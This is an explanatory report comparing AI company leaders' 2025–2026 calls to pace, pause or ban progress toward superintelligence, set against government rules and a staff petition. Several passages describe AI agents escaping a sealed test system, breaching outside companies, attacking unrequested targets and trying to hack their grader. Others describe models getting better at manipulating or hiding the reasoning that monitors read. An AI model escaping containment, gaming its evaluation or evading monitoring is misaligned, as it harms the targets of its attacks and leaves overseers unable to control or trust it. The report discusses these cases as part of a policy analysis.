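# Calls by AI Company Leaders to Slow the Approach to Superintelligence, Compared with Government Rules

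## Terms and background: slowing, pausing and banning

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four rival AI companies endorsed slower AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time with a plan for slowing the improvement of AI models. By 7 p.m., Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each posted in support, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

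OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the competing Claude models. SpaceX, the rocket company, owns an AI business called SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Google DeepMind, the AI unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, develops the Gemini models. Amodei, Altman and Musk are chief executives. Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who co-founded DeepMind, was also a chief executive until August 2026, when he became the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations, oversees the development of Gemini and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Hassabis's support therefore carries considerable scientific authority, but he does not set Gemini's schedule.

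### Superintelligence, the frontier and self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. The wording varies, even within one organisation. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, refers to AI that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release uses "most" instead of "essentially all". Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, set the bar at outperforming the whole of humanity, which is much harder than outperforming any one person. Loose wording does little harm when a company is describing its ambitions, but in a law against building superintelligence it would determine which projects were illegal.

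A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, and a frontier AI company is one that trains such models. The frontier moves quickly. One common measure is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete about half the time, where length means how long a person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and that two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of twelve hours, about 180 times as long. Any rule that defines the frontier by naming a particular model will soon be out of date.

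Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. People in the industry use the phrase in two senses, which explains some of their apparent disagreement. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with no human help, and wrote that "we are not there yet". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used it more loosely, for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and said this had begun across the industry. Kavukcuoglu also meant the looser sense when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in his unit's recent gains. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug successor systems.

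An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is an example of this work. The company gave a group of AI agents (models that can run code and work for hours without step-by-step instructions) an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing.

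The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The work is therefore good evidence that AI can do research when someone has already decided how to score the answer, but much weaker evidence that it can choose what to study.

Such work is now routine, at least by volume. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Running time is a poor measure of results, however. People still set the research priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

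If that human share keeps shrinking, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last, leaving less time to check it. Fortune (2026) described the feared outcome as an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems advance faster than people's ability to control them. OpenAI conceded that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely with systems that remain aligned, meaning that they act as people intend. An explosion may never happen, because speeding up one part of a process tends to expose the next slowest part. Anthropic has already found that people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. Shortages of computing power or electricity could also slow progress. But nobody can promise that these limits will prevent an explosion, and the calls to slow down are mostly based on that uncertainty.

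### Pacing, pause and prohibition

Writers often treat "slowdown", "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" as synonyms. In her 2025 article, for example, Nolan used "ban", "moratorium" and "halt" for the same open letter. To distinguish the terms, it helps to ask what slows down, for how long, and what ends the restraint.

| | What slows or stops | For how long | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | The rate at which AI capabilities improve; development continues | No set term | Nothing built in; the case for it weakens as safety work catches up |
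| Pause | Some or all frontier development | A limited time | A date or a condition |
| Prohibition | The building of superintelligence | Indefinitely | Conditions stated in the ban |

In September, the four leaders endorsed pacing. Amodei wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said companies would take the time they need to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman said that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The term was already in use in July, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026).

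A claim phrased like Altman's is hard to check because outsiders can see how fast models improve, but not how fast they would have improved otherwise. A company could release a stronger model every month and truthfully say that it was pacing. It could also take credit for a delay that had nothing to do with safety. In August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target, and Nolan listed the delay as one of the company's troubles rather than a safety precaution.

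A pause is easier to recognise than a slowdown. The best-known proposal for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March with more than 31,000 signatures, including Musk's. The signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit compliance.

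The six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested was narrower than much of the argument about it implied. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that other AI research could continue and that products already on the market could stay there. It suggested setting the limit by the total computation used in a training run, a rough proxy for how powerful the resulting model will be. Some objected that other countries would catch up, and the institute replied that six months was too short for that. It also acknowledged that the wider reforms it wanted, such as new regulators and the tracking of large computing facilities, would take longer than six months, and the pause was partly a way to build political will for them.

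No general pause followed, and companies went on to train far more powerful systems. Amodei still thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying them for alignment risks to experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. This is a fair objection to the technical half of the proposal, but a weaker one to the policy half, because a government does not need a dangerous model to set up a regulator or an auditing system.

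Anthropic argues that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The 2023 letter called for an immediate pause of a minimum length, but it set no test for resuming and named no one to adjudicate. It also asked for verification without explaining how to do it. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, ties the decision to stop to tests for dangerous capabilities and notes that earlier calls for a moratorium did not. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that companies should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

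A single company can also pause part of its own work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the newest models it meant to release. It strengthened its controls during the pause and continued other research. The pause had a clear trigger, but the company itself decided when the danger had passed.

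The one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. It sets no timetable. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, the strategist and ally of Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reported in its newsletter soon afterwards that the statement had over 50,000 signatures.

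The institute published a poll of US adults alongside it, in which 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is provably safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't quite follow, because people who don't support the status quo may be undecided, or may want some regulation and have no view on superintelligence. The 64% figure is better evidence of opposition, though it comes from an organisation that was campaigning for that position.

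Some supporters are uneasy with the word "ban". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). To Russell, it simply requires adequate safety measures, much as a drug maker has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. That reading fits the first condition but not the second, under which superintelligence would stay illegal if the public did not want it, even if every scientist thought it safe. It is also unclear who would declare a scientific consensus or how anyone would measure public buy-in.

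The letter and the Statement also differ in what they would stop. The 2023 pause would have interrupted the next round of training at every leading company. The 2025 prohibition concerns a kind of system that nobody had built. A company could comply with it while training ordinary models as fast as it liked, up to a limit that the Statement does not define precisely. Pacing, by contrast, limits the speed of development but not what a company eventually builds, so a company could pace its work and still reach superintelligence. A person could consistently support the prohibition, pacing, or both.

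### Promises and law

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires a company to make. Binding regulation consists of legal duties, with an authority that can punish breaches. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that it and its competitors should be required to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly, which would be binding regulation. It also made a voluntary commitment, writing that it planned to keep publishing such information even without a requirement. OpenAI can abandon that plan whenever it chooses, but if Congress passed the requirement, the company could stop only if the law allowed it.

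Pacing and pauses can be voluntary or imposed by a government. The 2023 signatories asked for a voluntary pause first, and for a government moratorium if that failed. A prohibition, meaning a legal ban, needs a government from the start.

Promises and laws can be compared on enforceability and accountability. Enforceability is whether someone outside the company can detect and penalize a breach. Accountability is whether those who decide must answer to others who can question, overrule or replace them. An arrangement can have one without the other. For example, a company might sign a contract with heavy penalties for missing a safety check, but still let one person decide how dangerous a model it will build, with nobody able to object.

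## The first calls, from November 2025 to early September 2026

The September endorsements followed ten months of more cautious statements. In November 2025, OpenAI said only that the field might one day have to decide whether to slow down. By the following summer, OpenAI and Anthropic were both asking for a way to slow down. The statements are easiest to compare by what would trigger a slowdown, who would carry it out, what would slow, and what the speaker's own company promised.

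### Two texts of 6 November 2025

In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI briefly raised the possibility of a slowdown. It argued that safety experiments could inform global decisions, "like whether the whole field should slow development" as systems come closer to recursive self-improvement. It did not say how close they would have to come before development should slow, or who would decide, and it made no promise about its own pace. Its firmest position was that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". That rule restricts only the use of such systems, so a company could follow it and still build superintelligence before knowing how to control it.

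OpenAI was also unsure how AI would develop. If AI turns out to be a "normal" technology, it wrote, society will have time to adapt, and models at about the 2025 level need very little new regulation. If superintelligence arrives at unprecedented speed, ordinary regulation may not achieve much, and companies will have to work closely with the governments of several countries. In both cases, OpenAI wanted frontier AI companies to agree on safety principles and on ways to make their race less intense. It compared this to developing building codes and fire standards. The comparison makes the proposal sound stronger than it was, because inspectors can close an unsafe building, while OpenAI was proposing an agreement among the companies themselves.

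OpenAI also made a modest forecast, expecting AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. In September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, the company announced that an unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Progress had been faster than OpenAI forecast, which probably explains much of the change in tone over that period.

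Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) on the same day. In it, he announced a new team that would build a restricted kind of superintelligence, focused on particular fields and with limited autonomy. He offered limits on what Microsoft would build, but he wanted technology to accelerate and did not ask anyone to slow down.

He argued that a system able to keep improving itself would have to be contained forever, by every company and government at once, and that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee that. He thought a system confined to one field should be easier to control, and gave the example of MAI-DxO, Microsoft's medical software, which solved 85% of a set of very hard diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. By his account, doctors solved about 20% at best.

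Suleyman's limits are looser than they sound. He wrote only that his systems "tend towards the domain specific", and the first product he listed was a very general one, an AI companion to help anyone learn, work and cope with daily life. He gave no test for how much autonomy is too much. He recognized that restraint could be a disadvantage because developers of less safe systems might move faster, and he called this a collective action problem that companies and governments would have to solve together. Most of the later calls start from this problem.

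### January: Amodei asks for legislation

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. The essay, about 20,000 words long, predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Quartz read the essay as mainly arguing that nobody in the AI race could be trusted to slow it down.

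In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's argument that commercial competition would make it harder and harder for companies to focus on the danger of AI systems acting against human wishes, and that "the only solution is legislation". Amodei first wanted transparency laws, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which make companies disclose their safety practices but would not have slowed them down. He wanted more exact rules to follow if clearer thresholds of risk appeared. He also wanted no sales of advanced chips, chip-making tools or data centres to China, and this was the measure most likely to slow anyone's AI development. Mowshowitz thought transparency was a fine place to start, but worried that Anthropic, which had been reluctant about even modest bills, would not go much further.

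In his January essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep training Claude to follow a written set of principles and that its co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth, but he did not offer to delay Anthropic's own work. Kahn found the economic remedies, including a progressive tax, more newsworthy than the warnings. He also called the essay "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, because the safety measures Amodei praised set Anthropic's products apart. Critics have made similar charges about later calls. Readers cannot establish a speaker's motive from an essay, but they can check whether the speaker accepted a sacrifice, such as a delay to the company's own work.

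### June: the option to pause

Anthropic went much further on 4 June, in the article that described how much of its research AI was doing. It wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that society and alignment research could catch up. It argued that developers lacked a way to check that the others had stopped. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that kept training in secret could take the lead.

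Anthropic also said it "expect[ed]" to join a slowdown if a verification system existed and other developers at or near the frontier slowed down in a way it could verify. Nobody had built such a system, so the commitments Anthropic could keep immediately were to research one, bring policymakers and rival companies together to discuss the problem, and publish the results. It did not specify the trigger, end point or adjudicator that it thought a credible pause needed.

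Some coverage overstated the request. In *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, Nolan (2026) described Anthropic as urging an industry-wide pause, when it had asked for the ability to pause. She also pointed out that the company was about to sell shares to the public. The timing is awkward for Anthropic, but it isn't clear evidence of a sales tactic. A dramatic account of Claude's abilities might attract investors, but a serious prospect of having to stop might put them off.

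Four days later, on 8 June, OpenAI's leaders made a similar request. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading AI projects, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not specify what would make slowing necessary, who would decide, or whether OpenAI would accept the decision.

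In the same post they said they aimed to build an automated AI researcher, and that they expected AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* pointed out that this was a retreat from the previous autumn, when the company had aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by that date. The Decoder still thought that the call for a brake sat "somewhat awkwardly" beside such ambitious goals.

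Altman and Pachocki believe that alignment is a hard research problem and that people will need AI's help to solve it. On that view, stopping work on the automated researcher would also stop part of the safety effort. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the automated researcher helping safety at least as much as it speeds up everything else, and their post contained no evidence on that.

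Amodei published his second essay of the year, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also in June. He wrote that transparency was no longer enough, because Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had revealed in April, had made the danger to computer security plain. He now wanted binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the US agency that certifies aircraft. Independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release.

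Blocking a release would not necessarily slow development, because the company could keep training its next model, and might use the blocked one to help, unless the law treated internal use as deployment. Amodei did not say whether it should. He thought the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures, but he didn't want to "get ahead of ourselves". His caution came partly from Anthropic's own safety rules. He warned that items that turn out to matter very little can easily take up 95% of the work of complying with a fixed list of requirements, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. Three months later he published a plan for slowing development.

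By the end of June, then, the companies' leaders had proposed restraints of quite different kinds.

| Text | Trigger | Who would act | What they would limit | The company's own promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2025 | Approach of recursive self-improvement | "The whole field" | Possibly, development | None on speed |
| Suleyman, November 2025 | None; the limits apply from the start | Microsoft, then companies and governments together | The autonomy and range of systems | To build only within limits |
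| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Clearer thresholds of risk | Legislators | Company conduct, beginning with disclosure | None on speed |
| Anthropic, 4 June 2026 | Not specified | Frontier developers in several countries | Frontier development | Expected to join a verifiable slowdown |
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June 2026 | "When needed" | An international organisation | Frontier development | None on speed |
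| Amodei, June 2026 | Unacceptable risk found by independent testers | Government | Release of a model | Money to support a legislative proposal |

### The July security incident

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed-off test system, got online and breached at least two other companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which runs a widely used website for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training.

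Altman then said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels". He was talking about defending other people's computers against systems that already existed, whereas in November his company had mentioned slowing down as a way to study future systems more carefully. On 29 July he told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

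The incident also changed the views of people outside the companies. Mowshowitz had opposed forcing a general slowdown, which he thought premature with the tools available. After the incident, he wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI in particular might have to halt and deal with severe misalignment, and that its rivals should check whether they had to do the same.

The incident is limited evidence that a slowdown is needed, because the agents were not building their own successors and better security might have contained them. It is much stronger evidence that a leading company could fail to contain the systems it already had. That failure changed the argument, because people who feared a loss of control no longer had to rely on forecasts.

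### The petition of 28 July

A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, and OpenAI helped with the wording.

The petition's signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said society may need to buy time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to back an international effort to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" the automated development of AI.

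That request covers only AI development carried out by AI, and it asks for tools without asking anyone to use them. Someone who believed the current pace was perfectly safe could still sign. Mowshowitz considered this the petition's great strength, because people with very different views of the danger could sign the same text.

Fortune called the language "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested that the signatories were taking the political mood in Washington into account. The government had already begun to hold up individual models. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its capabilities. The government could therefore keep a finished model off the market, but no one had a way to slow research inside several companies, let alone several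 countries.

#### Who signed

The *Pacing the Frontier* list had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533 names, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62, according to a copy that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog that the total was 1,324 by early August.

Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed the petition. So did Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI. Notebookcheck also found the names of Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves endorsed the petition, but OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", and neither company attached a promise about its own speed. Mowshowitz noted that SpaceX was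 conspicuously missing.

These numbers are large for a public statement by employees, but most employees did not sign. The signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to one count that Mowshowitz quotes. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so the percentages are rough. They are also a poor guide to what everyone else thought, since the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior and well-known people.

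#### What the signatories disagreed about

Seventy of the first signatories left public comments, which akrolsmir preserved. They disagreed about whether the danger was already present. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans, with no known way to control them, "an insane and suicidal thing to do". Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

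They also disagreed about who should act. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation at once, because she considered the risks too serious for voluntary commitments. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wrote that the United States should keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Michael Thiessen, an engineer at Google, believed China was willing to cooperate and wanted to take up the offer.

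Several signatories worried that a slowdown could itself cause harm. Danny Sawyer of Google thought a badly designed attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because an improvised one would be worse. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines feared that a slowdown would put control of AI into a few hands. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI described how this could happen: if rules cover only public models, companies may keep their most advanced systems private, where fewer people can use or inspect them, and AI will keep advancing.

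The petition is therefore good evidence that a thousand insiders wanted options, but not that they supported any particular slowdown, because many of them plainly did not agree on one.

#### What the critics said

Critics raised opposing objections. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky as saying, "It is their company. They could just stop." The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves. Others suspected the large companies of wanting rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Sinofsky's objection has more force against Amodei, who runs Anthropic, than against an engineer, and even Amodei could stop only his own company.

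Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, thought the petition far too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he objected that phrases such as "emerging risks" could mean either a few troublesome hacking incidents or the end of humanity, and that stronger security and oversight would be useless against a system that had seriously begun to improve itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate and defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. It probably was necessary, but it left governments with no indication of how dangerous things would have to become before anyone used the tools.

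A chief scientist's signature did not commit the company either. On the day Zhao signed, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' public statements were full of "doom" and argued that tight control of AI would betray the country's values.

### Early September: "An Alien Mind"

In the first days of September, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on all frontier AI companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing, and to keep working together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capabilities (New York State Assembly, 2026). They asked the companies not to wait for the federal government, which employees had asked for tools in July.

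In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) judged that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Scaling means training AI with more and more computing power. Earlier texts had treated the need to slow down as a possibility for some later date, but Pachocki said that date was near.

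He gave a technical reason. OpenAI's main way of checking whether its models are aligned is to read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company rewards a model for its results and tries never to reward or punish the reasoning, so the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there and researchers have a chance of finding it.

Pachocki reported that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line it wants to keep between reasoning and messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any of it down. He hoped that new techniques would help, but expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress.

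Pachocki argued that companies should scale only as far as their confidence in safety allows, which was closer to a trigger for slowing down than "when needed". He wanted to turn companies' voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". That promise went further than Anthropic's in June because it did not depend on rivals slowing down too, but OpenAI would still decide when withholding was needed.

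Pachocki also took the case for speed seriously. He thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing computer systems before attackers reach them. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In his view, researchers probably should not collectively choose to accelerate AI research greatly, but the current path led there. A reader could fairly take this as candour or as an excuse, but it explains how he could help to lead the race and also ask for a way to slow it.

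OpenAI emphasized this company policy three days later. Chris Lehane, who leads the company's dealings with governments, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard, and that meeting a safety standard should take priority over faster capability growth. He asked Congress for mandatory national rules and other countries for compatible standards on when development should slow or stop. He also offered to work on voluntary standards with rival companies immediately, with or without government support.

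Many people doubted that the companies meant it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had signed the July petition, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly", referring to Anthropic and OpenAI. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, including in Massachusetts, as Axios reported. Lehane, however, listed the audits in the Massachusetts bill among the measures OpenAI had supported. He admitted that the company had changed its mind about some California bills because of the recent jump in capabilities.

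The petitioners had asked the federal government for help, but it was no more encouraging. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters".

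## The September 2026 plan and who endorsed it

Four days after Bessent said the United States could not pause, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to improve their models more slowly, set out three steps for doing so, and committed Anthropic to the first immediately.

### "A middle way" and the race to the top

In this essay, Amodei uses the phrase "a middle way" to describe the strategy Anthropic has followed since its founding. One extreme was not building the technology at all, which he thought would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. The other was building it too fast, which he called reckless. Anthropic tried to avoid both by building carefully, succeeding commercially and getting AI companies to compete on safety. The phrase does not refer to pacing, which is an extra restraint on top of that strategy. Amodei wrote that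 over the past few months he had become convinced that the risks called for "even more prudence".

Amodei calls the competitive part of the strategy a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published on 30 November, explains how it works. Anthropic adopts some responsible practice, and a few job candidates choose the company because of it. Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

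Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a good part of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy overall.

His account of the recruits is an anecdote from an interested party. Better evidence came on 12 September, when Altman promised within hours to copy the first step of Amodei's plan. But that step, letting outside evaluators in, is much easier for a company than delaying its next model. Competition is much less likely to spread a difficult practice than an easy one, because any company that refuses the difficult one gains an advantage. This is probably why the rest of the plan relies on coordination.

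### Why slow down now

One of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation. He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and wrote that companies should pursue it very carefully, "if at all".

The other was the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents had been trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported. Their behavior as a group alarmed Amodei. He wrote that they acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificing themselves for the group's success and trying to hack the program that was grading them.

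Nobody was hurt in the July incident, and the economic damage was small. Amodei argued that a group of more capable agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He noted that milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and asked every frontier AI company to act as if the July incident had been its own.

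The forecast is the weakest part of this argument. It extrapolates from one severe case and depends on attackers improving faster than defenders. But defenders will have stronger AI too, as Pachocki had pointed out less than a week earlier. Still, a group of agents that could shut down a few hospitals would be enough to justify more caution, even without a botnet that covers the whole internet.

The two reasons also favour somewhat different remedies. If the danger is that AI research is speeding up, the obvious response is to limit how companies use AI in that research. If it is that agents escape from tests, a company might do more good by improving its security and alignment training, and might not have to slow down for long.

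### What the extra time is for

Amodei thought researchers could learn too little from the models of 2023 to justify a pause, but he calls current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when companies build it badly. He believes that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also wanted the public to have more time to decide how to use the technology.

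The benefit depends on how companies use the time. A company that spent its extra year adding product features would be no safer at the end. Amodei recognised this and wrote that the stakes were too high for pacing to be "an empty exercise".

People who fear superintelligence disagree with Amodei mainly about whether a year or two would be enough. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policies for it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work. Amodei stated his figure as a belief and did not show how he reached it. Lifland's estimate is also a judgement, and nobody has a reliable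 way to measure how much alignment research remains.

Amodei still rejects a full stop. In his November sequel, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that democracies must not let authoritarian states build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince it.

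The danger of authoritarian states getting ahead is a good reason for the United States not to pause alone, but a much weaker reason to oppose a pause that China also joined and both sides could verify. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume, as slowly as they could without losing. That plan risks losing part of the American lead without getting an international slowdown, while Amodei's risks running out of time before anyone has solved alignment.

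The argument from benefits also applies to pacing, though less strongly. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so any delay could lead to deaths. He wrote that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He evidently thinks the delay is justified despite that risk.

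### The three steps

The first step is to place embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors with continuing, employee-like access, in every frontier AI company. Amodei suggested METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as one example. The evaluators would check whether a company was following its safety practices and keeping its commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the company's finished models and how it trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require the other companies to do the same.

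The plan includes evaluators to make later promises verifiable. In June, Anthropic had identified the lack of such verification as a gap. Evaluators do not slow development by themselves, since a company could give them on-site access and continue training at full speed.

In the second step, which is meant to slow AI development, frontier AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Under one reading of "unchecked", companies could improve their models as fast as they like, provided that someone checks each stage. The limit would then slow a company only when the checks took longer than the training.

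In the third step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. In his November summary of the plan, Amodei said the United States should seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

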